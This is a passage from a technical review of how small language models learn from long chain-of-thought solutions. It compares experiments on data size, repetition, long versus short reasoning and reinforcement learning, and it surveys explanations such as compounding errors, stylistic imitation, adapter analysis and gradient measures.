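where the batch size is the number of solutions that training averages over before each update. The smallest run made four passes with batches of 8, so it had $8{,}000 \times 4 / 8 = 4{,}000$ updates. The largest made two passes with batches of 128, which gives about 3,400. The number of updates was therefore similar, but each update in the largest run drew on sixteen times as many solutions, at the same learning rate.

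Small batches make updates noisier, which could account for part of the fall at 8,000 solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues also saw a smaller loss with larger batches, although those runs also had fewer updates. Luo, Li and colleagues chose their settings after a preliminary search, so the smallest run was probably not badly configured. But a run with 8,000 solutions and larger batches would have shown how much of the recovery came from new examples.

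Repeating the same examples can also help a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates fixed and varied how many different solutions the student saw. The students were base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 long solutions, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 solutions. The share of answers it finished rose from 24% to about 89%.

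In a second experiment, Olmo 3 7B was trained on maths solutions generated by Qwen3-8B. The batch size was one, so the number of updates equals the number of solutions times the number of passes.

| Different solutions | Passes | Updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 | 10.6 |
| 25,600 | 1 | 25,600 | 13.3 |
| 6,400 | 4 | 25,600 | 24.1 |
| 400 | 16 | 6,400 | 26.1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 25,600 | 35.5 |

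Adding three more passes to a single pass over 6,400 solutions improves the student by 13.5 points, while adding 19,200 new solutions improves it by only 2.7. New solutions still help once the student has seen each one often enough. At 16 passes, going from 400 to 1,600 solutions adds 9.4 points. With a much weaker teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase adds only 0.2.

More passes over the data can't explain the recovery in *Through the Valley*, because the number of passes fell from four to two as the data grew. But the students trained on 8,000 solutions might have improved with more passes. Li and colleagues' students saw each solution twice, and Lan and colleagues' saw each one three times, which may not be enough to learn to finish a long answer.

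It is less clear whether repetition would help a very small student. The smallest student that Kopiczko and colleagues trained, Qwen3-4B, averaged 29% with eight passes, its best result, but only 12% with 128 passes over 400 solutions. Both larger students benefited from more repetition. The students were also base models, with no instruction tuning for the training to disrupt, so the experiment doesn't test whether repetition prevents the initial fall in an instruction-tuned student.

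### Long against short with a million examples

A fair test of long CoT at a larger scale needs a student trained on short solutions to the same problems. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) include such students in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every prompt both with and without extended reasoning, then trained one copy of each student on each set of answers. The teacher's answers to maths problems usually include some working even without extended reasoning, so the study roughly compares long and short CoT.

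The students were five Qwen2.5 base models. One training set had 1.3 million general prompts and the other had 300,000 maths prompts, and each student made one pass over the data. The next table gives the average scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, three maths tests without answer options.

| Student | General prompts, short | General prompts, long | Maths prompts, short | Maths prompts, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
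| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 59.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.3 | 81.3 |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, short CoT was better for every student up to 3B. Here, long CoT is better from 1.5B upwards with either training set, and the 3B student gains at least 12 points from it. The size at which long CoT becomes better therefore differs between experiments, even within the Qwen2.5 family.

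The amount of data is probably one reason for the change, because Luo, Li and colleagues saw the recovery within a single experiment. But the two comparisons also used different teachers, and Li and colleagues' students were instruction-tuned. A positive gap also doesn't show that a student improved on Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size.

For the 0.5B student, long CoT is 5.3 points worse with 300,000 maths prompts and 4.7 points better with 1.3 million general prompts. This fits the earlier finding that 220,000 maths solutions were too few for a student of this size. These results suggest that even a 0.5B model may be able to use long CoT if it is trained on enough varied data. But the two sets also differ in subject, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

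The subject of the prompts also affects the students trained on short answers, so the long CoT gap can be misleading. For the 1.5B student, the gap is 19.6 points with general prompts and 3.2 with maths prompts. Most of that difference comes from the short-CoT copy, which scores 12.4 points lower with general prompts than with maths prompts, while the long-CoT copy scores 4.0 points higher.

Long reasoning still hurts small students more than large ones on general tasks. After training the students on the maths prompts, Boizard and colleagues tested them on tasks without answer options, such as answering questions about a passage and following instructions. The 0.5B student scored 23.6 points lower with long CoT than with short CoT, the 3B student 11.2 points lower, and the 14B student only 1.6 points lower. Training on long mathematical reasoning evidently carries over to ordinary tasks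 much better in large models.

Students given equal numbers of examples also received unequal amounts of training, because the long answers were 5 to 20 times longer than the short ones. On open-ended maths, a 7B student trained on short answers to the general prompts scored about the same as a 1.5B student trained on long ones, and took 1.6 times less computation to train. Someone with a fixed amount of computation for training might therefore prefer a larger model and short answers, if the model fits on the intended hardware.

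When the students trained on short answers first and long ones afterwards, a training set with 25% long answers gave most of the benefit of training only on long answers. For the general prompts, 25% is about 325,000 long answers. The main exceptions were the 0.5B and 1.5B students on general multiple-choice questions.

### The same pattern in programming

He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, found a similar fall and recovery in competitive programming. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 long solutions from R1 and another reasoning model. They tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

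After training on 1,000 solutions, each student's score fell to less than half its baseline. After 10,000, it was around 50% above baseline. Llama's score roughly doubled between 10,000 and 30,000 solutions. Qwen's rose from a baseline of 12.6% to 26.4% with 30,000.

The team also recorded how many answers ended within 32,000 tokens and how many began with the marker that opens the teachers' reasoning.

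| Training solutions | Qwen, finished | Qwen, with marker | Llama, finished | Llama, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 14% | 46% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 30,000 | 58% | 57% | 71% | 71% |

After training on 1,000 solutions, Qwen finished fewer than one answer in five, so it could not have scored above 18% even if every finished answer had been correct. This explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama finished fewer answers after 10,000 solutions than after 1,000, yet its score more than tripled. A much larger share of its finished answers must have been correct.

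Unlike in the maths experiment, the number of updates grew with the data. Every run made five passes with batches of 128, which gives about 39 updates for 1,000 solutions and 1,170 for 30,000. The fall at 1,000 solutions might be due to very little training. More passes over the same solutions would have tested this, and the results of Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the extra passes could have made a large difference.

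The kind of problem matters too. He and colleagues trained the original Qwen model on 4,000 solutions to easy and medium problems, and it scored 17.9%. With 4,000 solutions to hard problems, it scored 13.7%. Both scores are above the baseline, so for this student the fall must end before 4,000 examples, at least with problems from this source. In maths, 8,000 solutions were still too few for the 7B student. The number of examples needed to get past the fall evidently varies, even among students of the same size.

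It made almost no difference whether the teacher's answers were right. Qwen scored 18.5% after training on 6,000 correct solutions and 18.2% after training on 6,000 incorrect ones. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that maths solutions with wrong final answers were about as useful as correct ones, perhaps because the wrong answers came from harder problems. The usual practice of keeping only correct answers may therefore discard useful data when long solutions are scarce.

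Students of this size improve much more with larger datasets. *rStar-Coder*, a large collection of long solutions checked against test cases, raised Qwen2.5 7B from 17.4% to 57.3% on LiveCodeBench and the 14B model from 23.3% to 62.5%. The two studies report different starting scores for the 7B model, so they did not test it in the same way, and the checked problems may have helped as well as the amount of data. Neither study trained a comparable student on short solutions.

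### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a drop in performance after fine-tuning might not matter if the student model recovers during this later stage. Luo, Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. They ran reinforcement learning on three versions of each model: the original instruction-tuned model, a copy fine-tuned on 8,000 long solutions, and a copy fine-tuned on 128,000. Training used about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem and a reward only for a correct final answer.

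At all three sizes, the copies trained on 8,000 solutions had lower accuracy and longer answers throughout reinforcement learning than the models with no long-CoT training. The copies trained on 128,000 solutions improved faster and finished well ahead of both.

The 0.5B student still scored below the baseline after fine-tuning on 128,000 long CoT solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by more than 60% in relative terms, to 13% above the baseline, but improved the original instruction-tuned model only slightly. A model whose score drops after fine-tuning can therefore end up either worse or better after reinforcement learning, and the outcome seems to depend on the amount of long CoT in its training data.

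One possible reason is that a student with enough long-CoT training already includes useful reasoning in its answers but writes too much around it. The fine-tuned students' answers shortened rapidly early in reinforcement learning. Attempts were limited to 8,192 tokens, so a student that reached the limit without answering earned no reward. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish, since failing to finish was much of the smallest students' difficulty in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

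A developer who chose training data by the score immediately after fine-tuning would have rejected the 128,000 long solutions for the 0.5B student, although they led to the best final model. The experiment again had no short-CoT version of the training data, so it doesn't show whether long CoT prepares a student for reinforcement learning better than the same number of short solutions would.

### Small models trained on very large sets

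Some released models with fewer than two billion parameters reason at length and score far higher than any small student in the experiments described so far. An early example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek's six students. It started as a maths-specialised Qwen2.5 model and had no reinforcement learning.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) first trained Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B on solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview. Both models then wrote longer and more sophisticated reasoning, but did worse on MATH and AIME 2024 than before, so the paper used DeepSeek's distilled models instead. DeepSeek's success at 1.5B can't be attributed to the amount of training data alone, because its teacher and starting model were also different.

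A later model, VibeThinker-1.5B, started from the same maths-specialised base. The Chinese company Sina Weibo released it in November 2025, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, describe its training and compare it with other small models:

| Model | Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 6.7 | 4.3 | 58.5 |
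| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 28.5 | 22.7 | 82.9 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's distilled model | 43.1 | 31.5 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | 48.3 | 36.8 | 93.4 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 74.4 | 95.0 |

VibeThinker slightly outscored the original R1, which is more than 400 times larger and got 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 70.0% on AIME 2025. Training VibeThinker after pretraining cost about $7,800 in computing time.

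Its fine-tuning stage aimed for variety. The team regularly saved copies of the model during training and tested them in algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. For each subject, they chose the copy most likely to get at least one correct answer in several attempts, then averaged the parameters of the four chosen copies. Next, they used reinforcement learning, first on maths with a limit of 16,000 tokens, then on maths with 32,000, and finally on programming. They gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time, because it had the most to learn from them.

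These scores show that a 1.5B model can use long reasoning in mathematics. VibeThinker's knowledge is more limited. It scored 46.7% on GPQA-Diamond, while R1 scored 71.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models may have an inherent disadvantage in broad knowledge, which long reasoning would not remove.

The scores do not show that long CoT is better than short CoT for a model of this size. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of fine-tuning examples or the model's score before reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each stage is unknown. Reinforcement learning can contribute a lot. In DeepScaleR, it raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's distilled model by nearly 15 points. Calculating a long CoT gap for VibeThinker would require fine-tuning a second copy on short solutions to the same problems and then giving it the same reinforcement learning.

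## Why would a small model learn less from detailed reasoning?

VibeThinker shows that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can learn to reason at length, so small size alone doesn't explain why students of that size do worse when trained on a few thousand long solutions than on short ones. Possible explanations include errors that accumulate over a long answer, students picking up the style before the skill, missing knowledge, and differences in how training on long solutions changes the student's parameters. Some students may also get little use out of the written steps. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions.

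### Errors that accumulate

Suppose each step of a solution is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. A solution of $n$ steps is then correct with probability $p^n$. With 99% reliability per step, a student gets 82% of 20-step solutions right but only 13% of 200-step solutions. With 99.9% reliability, it gets 82% of 200-step solutions right. A small difference in reliability per step could therefore decide whether a student can use long solutions, even though it matters less in short ones.

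*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a theoretical paper from 2026, analyses how errors compound in this way, on the assumption that later tokens never undo an earlier error. Long CoT breaks that assumption, because much of its length consists of checks and corrections. If the student catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the probability of a correct answer becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

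With $p = 0.99$ and $c = 0.9$, a 200-step solution succeeds 82% of the time, the same as a 20-step solution without any checking. If the student catches only half its errors, the 200-step solution succeeds 37% of the time. For almost any $p$ close to 1, a solution with ten times as many steps needs a catch rate of about 90% to match the shorter, unchecked one. So in this simple model, whether long CoT helps depends on how well the student checks its work, and hardly at all on how reliable its individual steps are.

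The model leaves out some benefits of long reasoning, such as finding a second method when the first one fails. It also leaves out the risk that a student will "correct" a step that was right.

Independence can also fail in the other direction, if an odd passage makes the next one more likely to go wrong. This is a risk because the student trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examines this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on text from two much larger teachers. Even when reading a teacher's text, the student was much less confident about the next step than the teacher was. The paper concludes that once the student writes for itself, small departures from the teacher's style build up, and errors build up with them. In that case $p$ falls as the answer gets longer, and the formula above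 overestimates the chance of success.

Luo, Li and colleagues used arithmetic to test whether errors accumulate, because a wrong answer to an ordinary maths problem can also come from missing knowledge or misreading the question. They generated 400 expressions with 5 to 15 operations on whole numbers from 1 to 100, keeping every intermediate result a whole number. After training on 8,000 long solutions, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30% in accuracy, while its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Most of the other students also got worse as their answers got longer. The exceptions were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had solved fewer than 20% of the problems to begin with. Accuracy recovered with more training data, as it did on the ordinary maths tests.

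This is what we would expect if errors accumulate over longer answers, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The training that lengthened the answers also changed the student's parameters, which may have made each calculation less reliable. Separating the two effects would require varying the length of the answers without changing the parameters.

One of the printed examples suggests that poor checking matters at least as much as the number of steps. The problem is

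$$(14 \times 21 \times 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) - 11 + 59 + 71 + 60 = 11{,}440.$$

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B solves the problem correctly, adding 59 to 11,250 in a single step. After training on 8,000 long solutions, it splits the 59 into 50 and 9, and writes that 11,250 plus 50 is 11,290, which puts every later total out by ten. The model repeats the addition several times, makes the same mistake each time, and marks it "Correct". It also tries a second method, makes a different mistake, and gets 11,340. It then rejects the second method on the grounds that it misapplies the order of operations, and answers 11,430. The response is more than 5,000 tokens long.

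A single mistake made this answer wrong, and it happened in a sub-step that the shorter solution didn't contain. The student checked its work several times, but the checks weren't independent of the original calculation, so they made the solution longer but no more reliable. A copy trained on 64,000 solutions also checks its work repeatedly, and gets 11,440.

Modest models can sometimes follow long chains of reasoning. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of up to 128 simple if-then inferences about random symbols, and most could follow the longest ones. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B scored 70% at that length, which would require about 99.7% reliability per step if errors were independent. But the benchmark involves no training, most of its models are larger than the students that do badly with long CoT, and its steps are about as easy as steps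 can be. The results show that having many steps doesn't by itself make a model fail, but a small student doing real mathematics may be much less reliable at each step.

### Style before skill

A student model could also pick up the wording of detailed reasoning before it learns to reason well. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appear in nearly every long solution and take few examples to learn. The student probably needs many more examples to learn when a check is worthwhile and how to carry it out properly. If so, a small training set should make its answers long and hesitant without making them better.

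Luo, Li and colleagues measured how often this reflective style appeared in 4,000 answers to MATH-500 problems. They identified it with a list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and with GPT-4o-mini's judgement. Among the Qwen students, the share of reflective answers rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 training examples. For the 1.5B and 3B students, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than non-reflective ones.

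Hard problems may call for both reflection and longer answers, so that difference in length doesn't prove that reflection makes answers longer. The difference also persisted at every data size, even where the students had regained their original scores. Reflection is therefore compatible with good results, and the harm must come from reflecting badly. Even the 14B student did worse after training on 8,000 examples, so small models aren't the only ones that imitate style first. They may differ from large ones mainly in how long they then take to learn the skill.

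Li and colleagues examined which words fine-tuning changed. They had a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B write an answer, then gave the same text to the original model one token at a time and recorded how highly it ranked each token the fine-tuned model had chosen. If the token was also the original model's first choice, fine-tuning had not changed the choice. The tokens with the largest shifts in rank were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let".

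This agrees with the idea that the student learns style first, but the measure would probably favour style words in any case. A competent model already ranks the only sensible continuation of "$14 \times 21 =$" first, whereas a sentence can begin in dozens of ways, so a change of habit shows up there most easily. Li and colleagues also found that style words shifted most after training on short solutions from a large teacher, yet the 3B student did about as well with that teacher as with a small one, so a shift in style doesn't necessarily lower scores. They analysed only this student, so we can't tell from this result whether small models change their style more than large ones do.

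### Removing the style from the student's weights

Observing a student's answers can't show whether the new style causes the lower scores, because style, length and accuracy all change together. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by finding the part of the student's parameters associated with the style and deleting it.

Kim and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA, which stores the learned change to each weight matrix as a separate matrix $\Delta W$, called an adapter. Their adapters can alter a layer's output along at most 16 directions. To find out which of these directions go with long, reflective reasoning, they averaged the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model in different proportions. They then used each blend as a teacher and trained a separate adapter on its solutions. As the ordinary model's share grew, the blended teachers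 stopped writing long reasoning fairly abruptly. Adapters trained on teachers from before that point shared about five to eight directions, which were largely missing from adapters trained on teachers from after it. Kim and colleagues call these shared directions a region.

If the columns of $V$ are the shared directions, then $VV^{\top}\Delta W$ is the part of the adapter that lies along them, and the removal test subtracts it:

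$$\Delta W' = \Delta W - VV^{\top}\Delta W.$$

The team applied this to the students trained on the pure reasoning models, without retraining them. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" fell from 22.0 to 0.6 per thousand words, and the average MATH-500 answer shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075.

Deleting any large part of what a student has learned might have this effect, so the experiment needed controls. One control removed the strongest directions outside the region. Another removed the adapter's largest components, most of which lie inside the region, and a third removed directions chosen at random from the adapter. The table shows the percentage of reflective words that remained after each edit, averaged over three students for each pair of teachers, and the mean score over all nine combinations.

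| Edit to the student trained on long CoT | Words left, Qwen 1.5B teachers | Words left, Qwen3 4B teachers | Words left, Llama 8B teachers | Mean MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.9 |
| Remove shared region | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 24.7 |
| Remove largest components | 28% | 6% | 11% | 21.0 |
| Remove random directions | 29% | 4% | 24% | 22.5 |
| Remove strongest directions outside region | 68% | 51% | 118% | 16.8 |
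| Student before any training | – | – | – | 26.9 |

The region clearly matters more than the directions outside it, although deleting those directions usually removed less of the adapter. But with the Qwen3 teachers, deleting random directions removed the reflective words almost as thoroughly as deleting the region did. It also recovered 8.6 of the 10.8 points that the student gained from deleting the region. The region accounts for roughly half to three quarters of the adapter, measured by squared size, so removing it comes close to undoing the training. Kim and colleagues conclude that the region is specific to the reasoning style, and not just the dominant part of the adapter, only for the Qwen 1.5B teachers and for one student of the Llama teachers.

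No edit raised the mean score above the students' 26.9% from before training. If the adapters had contained useful mathematical skill hidden under a bad style, removing the style would probably have left the students better than they started. With the Qwen3 and Llama teachers, removal brought each student to within 1.3 points of its original score, which looks like a return to the original model. But the Qwen2.5 0.5B student of the Qwen 1.5B teachers scored 20.2% after removal, compared with 35.1% before training, and 87% of its answers still opened with "Okay". Its training must have done some damage outside the region.

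Two further tests examined whether the harm comes from length or style. In one, Kim and colleagues left the adapter intact but cut off each response at about the length that removal had produced, then had the student produce a final answer. The mean score was only 16.0%, so truncation worked much less well than removal. This is some evidence that length alone does not cause the harm, though a truncated long solution is not equivalent to a complete short one.

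In the other test, they added the region to students trained on short CoT. At double strength, it made reflective words appear early in the answers of all nine combinations, but the students finished only about 5% of their answers, down from 89%. The region evidently produces the hesitant, open-ended style of long reasoning without the ability to finish it. This matches the looping answers that account for much of the smallest students' losses. However, every student in the study had about a billion parameters or fewer, so the results can't show how a larger student that benefits from the same solutions differs.

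### Missing knowledge

A long solution uses more facts and methods than a short one, and a student model that doesn't know them can only copy the words. On this view, small models learn less from long solutions mainly because they remember less of their pretraining. A small model with extra knowledge of the subject should then have a smaller long CoT gap.

This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 1.5B had a smaller gap than the general version and gained more from a large teacher. DeepSeek's 1.5B student and VibeThinker both started from the mathematics version, which may be further evidence.

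But a model specialised in mathematics has also been trained on, and has generated, many worked solutions. It might cope better with long CoT because it has learned more theorems, calculates more reliably, or predicts mathematical writing better. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

A second comparison suggests that knowledge is less important. Li and colleagues found that base models usually had a larger learnability gap than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Both versions share the same pretraining, so they should know roughly the same mathematics. Instruction tuning mainly adds practice in answering questions in an orderly way and then stopping, and that practice may be part of what a student model needs to handle long solutions. Boizard and colleagues trained a 1.5B base model on 300,000 maths prompts, and it did better with long CoT than with short, so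 larger training sets can apparently provide this practice too.

Missing knowledge also cannot explain the opposite results that Kajitsuka and colleagues found for the 0.5B student on Multistep Arithmetic and Object Counting, since neither task requires much knowledge. Missing knowledge may still contribute to the gap on competition mathematics.

### The size and shape of the updates

Another approach is to examine what a solution does to the student's parameters during training. For every solution, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, $G$, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, called its singular values. Two numbers summarise them. The nuclear norm is their sum,

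$$\lVert G \rVert_* = \sum_k \sigma_k,$$

and measures the overall size of the gradient. The effective rank measures how many patterns share that total:

$$\operatorname{ERank}(G) = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert G \rVert_*}.$$

For example, singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a nuclear norm of 4 and an effective rank of 4. Values of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same norm, but an effective rank of only about 1.4, because nearly all of the change follows one pattern.

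Lan and colleagues computed both numbers for Qwen2.5 students of three sizes, using long and short solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500. They averaged over all layers for four kinds of matrix (query, key, value and output) in the attention mechanism, which lets the model use information from earlier tokens. The loss was averaged per token, so long solutions didn't produce larger gradients just because they had more tokens. The table compares the gradients from long and short solutions.

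| Student | Increase in nuclear norm | Change in effective rank: query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5–23% | +0.32 | +0.28 | −1.97 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23–44% | −2.32 | −0.29 | −4.17 | −6.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58–80% | −2.22 | −1.98 | −4.73 | −5.60 |

Long solutions produce larger gradients than short ones at every model size, and the difference grows as the student gets larger. In students with 3B or more parameters, the gradients from long solutions are also more concentrated in a few patterns. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that larger students can turn long reasoning into strong, coherent updates, while smaller ones get a weaker and more scattered signal from it.

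The explanation is plausible, but these results don't establish it. The long CoT gap and the gradient difference both increase with size, but so would many quantities unrelated to learning from long solutions, and a shared trend across only three students is weak evidence of a cause. The effective rank also doesn't track the results closely. Its average drop is nearly the same at 3B (3.2) and 7B (3.6), yet on MATH-500 short CoT was eight points better for the 3B student and slightly worse for the 7B one.

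It isn't clear that a large, concentrated gradient is a good sign. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) found that high-quality training data produced gradients with lower nuclear norms and higher effective ranks than low-quality data did. By that standard, the long solutions in Lan and colleagues' experiment would be worse data for the 7B student than the short ones, but the student did slightly better with the long ones. The same paper reports similar gradient patterns across model sizes within a family, and the highest effective ranks for s1.1, a small set of long reasoning solutions. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025) cites an earlier finding that slow, step-by-step reasoning leads to smaller gradients. These studies compared different data and models, so they don't refute Lan and colleagues' measurements, but they show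 that a gradient's size and rank don't mean the same thing in every setting.

A large gradient may only mean that the solution is unlike what the student would have written. One could test whether gradients play a causal role by rescaling the updates from long solutions to match those from short ones and checking whether the long CoT gap changes. Until someone does this, the gradient results are best read as a correlation with the gap.

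### Does the student need to write the steps?

All these explanations assume that a student benefits from reasoning by writing it out and then using it to reach the answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) questioned this in an older study, *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They trained three small students on multiple-choice questions with reasoning from Mistral-7B-Instruct. One version put the reasoning before the answer, as usual. The other put the answer first, so the student answered before writing any reasoning and could skip the reasoning altogether at test time. They also shuffled the tokens of the reasoning into nonsense in both positions. The table averages the students' scores over three tests: CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, which covers everyday physical relationships such as friction and speed.

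| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.8 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 67.7 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 70.7 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| Shuffled reasoning, then answer | 36.4 | 34.5 | 27.2 |
| Answer, then shuffled reasoning | 70.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

All three student models did best when the answer came before the reasoning, and in that order it hardly mattered whether the reasoning made sense. Students trained on only the few tokens that most influenced the answer did about as well as those trained on the full text. The reasoning seems to have helped during training by linking the question to its answer, rather than by giving the student a procedure to follow.

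Putting the answer first also prevents mistakes in the student's explanation from affecting its answer. When the reasoning comes first, the student has to write a coherent explanation before it answers, and a bad one can lead it to a wrong answer. In the extreme case of the shuffled versions, students that learned to write nonsense before answering scored far below those trained on answers alone.

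GPT-2 gained more from real reasoning than from extra computation alone. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced the reasoning before the answer with meaningless placeholder tokens, GPT-2's score improved somewhat with up to about eleven tokens, then levelled off and declined, never matching its score with real reasoning.

These results come from experiments with short explanations, older models, and questions that often depend on recalling a single fact. Later work suggests that they don't carry over to mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B solved far more GSM8K problems after training on written reasoning than after training on answers alone. A student model can pick "rougher surface" from a list without writing out any steps, but it can rarely produce the result of a long calculation that way. For such problems, it has to write correct intermediate results before the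 answer.

The distinction may also explain why more detailed solutions hurt Chen and colleagues' BLOOM students on commonsense questions but not generally in mathematics. If commonsense questions don't require written steps, additional steps mainly give a weak student more chances to switch from the right answer to a wrong one. An easy test would be to train BLOOM on the fullest solutions with the answer moved to the front. If the detail no longer reduced accuracy, the harm would come from having to write it before answering rather than from training on it.

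## Does a stronger model need more reasoning steps or fewer?

The training experiments suggest that stronger student models often gain more from detailed or long solutions. But research on how models answer questions suggests that a stronger model should be able to solve the same problem in fewer steps, much as someone good at mental arithmetic has less need to write down every partial sum. Both can be right only if the reasoning that best trains a model differs from the reasoning it needs to solve a given problem.

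### Why written steps help at all

All the models here are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how much sequential work a model can do before it writes a token. Writing out intermediate results gets around the limit, because the model takes its own output as input and can continue from there.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute on an input of $n$ tokens if it may write a certain number of tokens before answering.

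| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Too little to simulate every finite-state machine |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any finite-state machine |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Such a machine can track five objects as people swap them, with each state representing who holds what. The limit in the first row assumes a standard but unproven conjecture about computational complexity.

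These results describe what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, which training may not find. Extra steps do no harm in this theory because a transformer could waste them, so the theory explains why a model needs to write steps but not why it might write too many.

Some tasks also require a minimum amount of reasoning. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) assumes a limit on how much information a model can carry past any point in its text, and proves that, under this assumption, the reasoning needed for certain tasks grows at least in proportion to the input. Leading models often used many more tokens than this minimum, so they could write less, but even a very strong model could not skip the steps on these tasks.

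Early experiments with prompts favoured longer reasoning. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) expanded and compressed the worked examples in their prompts. Compressing the examples lowered accuracy to about the level without any examples. Expanding them raised it, even when the added steps contained no new information, according to the summary in *C3oT* (2024). However, *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (2024) reanalysed several earlier studies and found that more complex worked examples helped only on problems that needed more than two steps.

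### Deriving the best number of steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, give a simple model of why reasoning can be too long. A task consists of $T$ operations, such as additions, and the solution divides them equally among $N$ steps. The model's capability, $M$, is roughly the largest number of operations that it can handle in one step. A step can go wrong in two ways. The model may get the answer to the sub-problem wrong, with probability $T/(NM)$, or it may set up the wrong sub-problem, with probability $\sigma$. The probability of a correct final answer is then

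$$A(N) = \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N,$$

where $\alpha$ does not depend on $N$. Adding steps makes each one easier, but every step brings another chance $\sigma$ of setting up the wrong sub-problem.

To find the best $N$, we take the logarithm of $A(N)$ and set its derivative to zero. Writing $x$ for the error rate $T/(NM)$, this gives

$$\ln(1-x) + \frac{x}{1-x} = -\ln(1-\sigma).$$

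This equation contains only $x$ and $\sigma$, so the noise $\sigma$ alone determines the best error rate per step. The best number of steps is then $N^* = T/(Mx)$. If $\sigma = 0.02$, then $x \approx 0.177$ and $N^*$ is about $5.7\,T/M$.

With this fixed noise, doubling capability halves the best number of steps, and doubling difficulty doubles it. But Wu and colleagues assume that noise grows with difficulty, with $\sigma = T/C$ for a constant $C$, because it is harder to pick out the right sub-problem from a longer task. Doubling the difficulty then raises the best number of steps by only about 50%. The table starts from a task with $T = M$.

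| Change from the starting case | Noise per step | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 5.7 |
| Capability doubles | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Difficulty doubles, noise stays fixed | 0.02 | 11.3 |
| Difficulty doubles, noise doubles too | 0.04 | 8.4 |
| Capability doubles, noise falls to a tenth | 0.002 | 8.2 |

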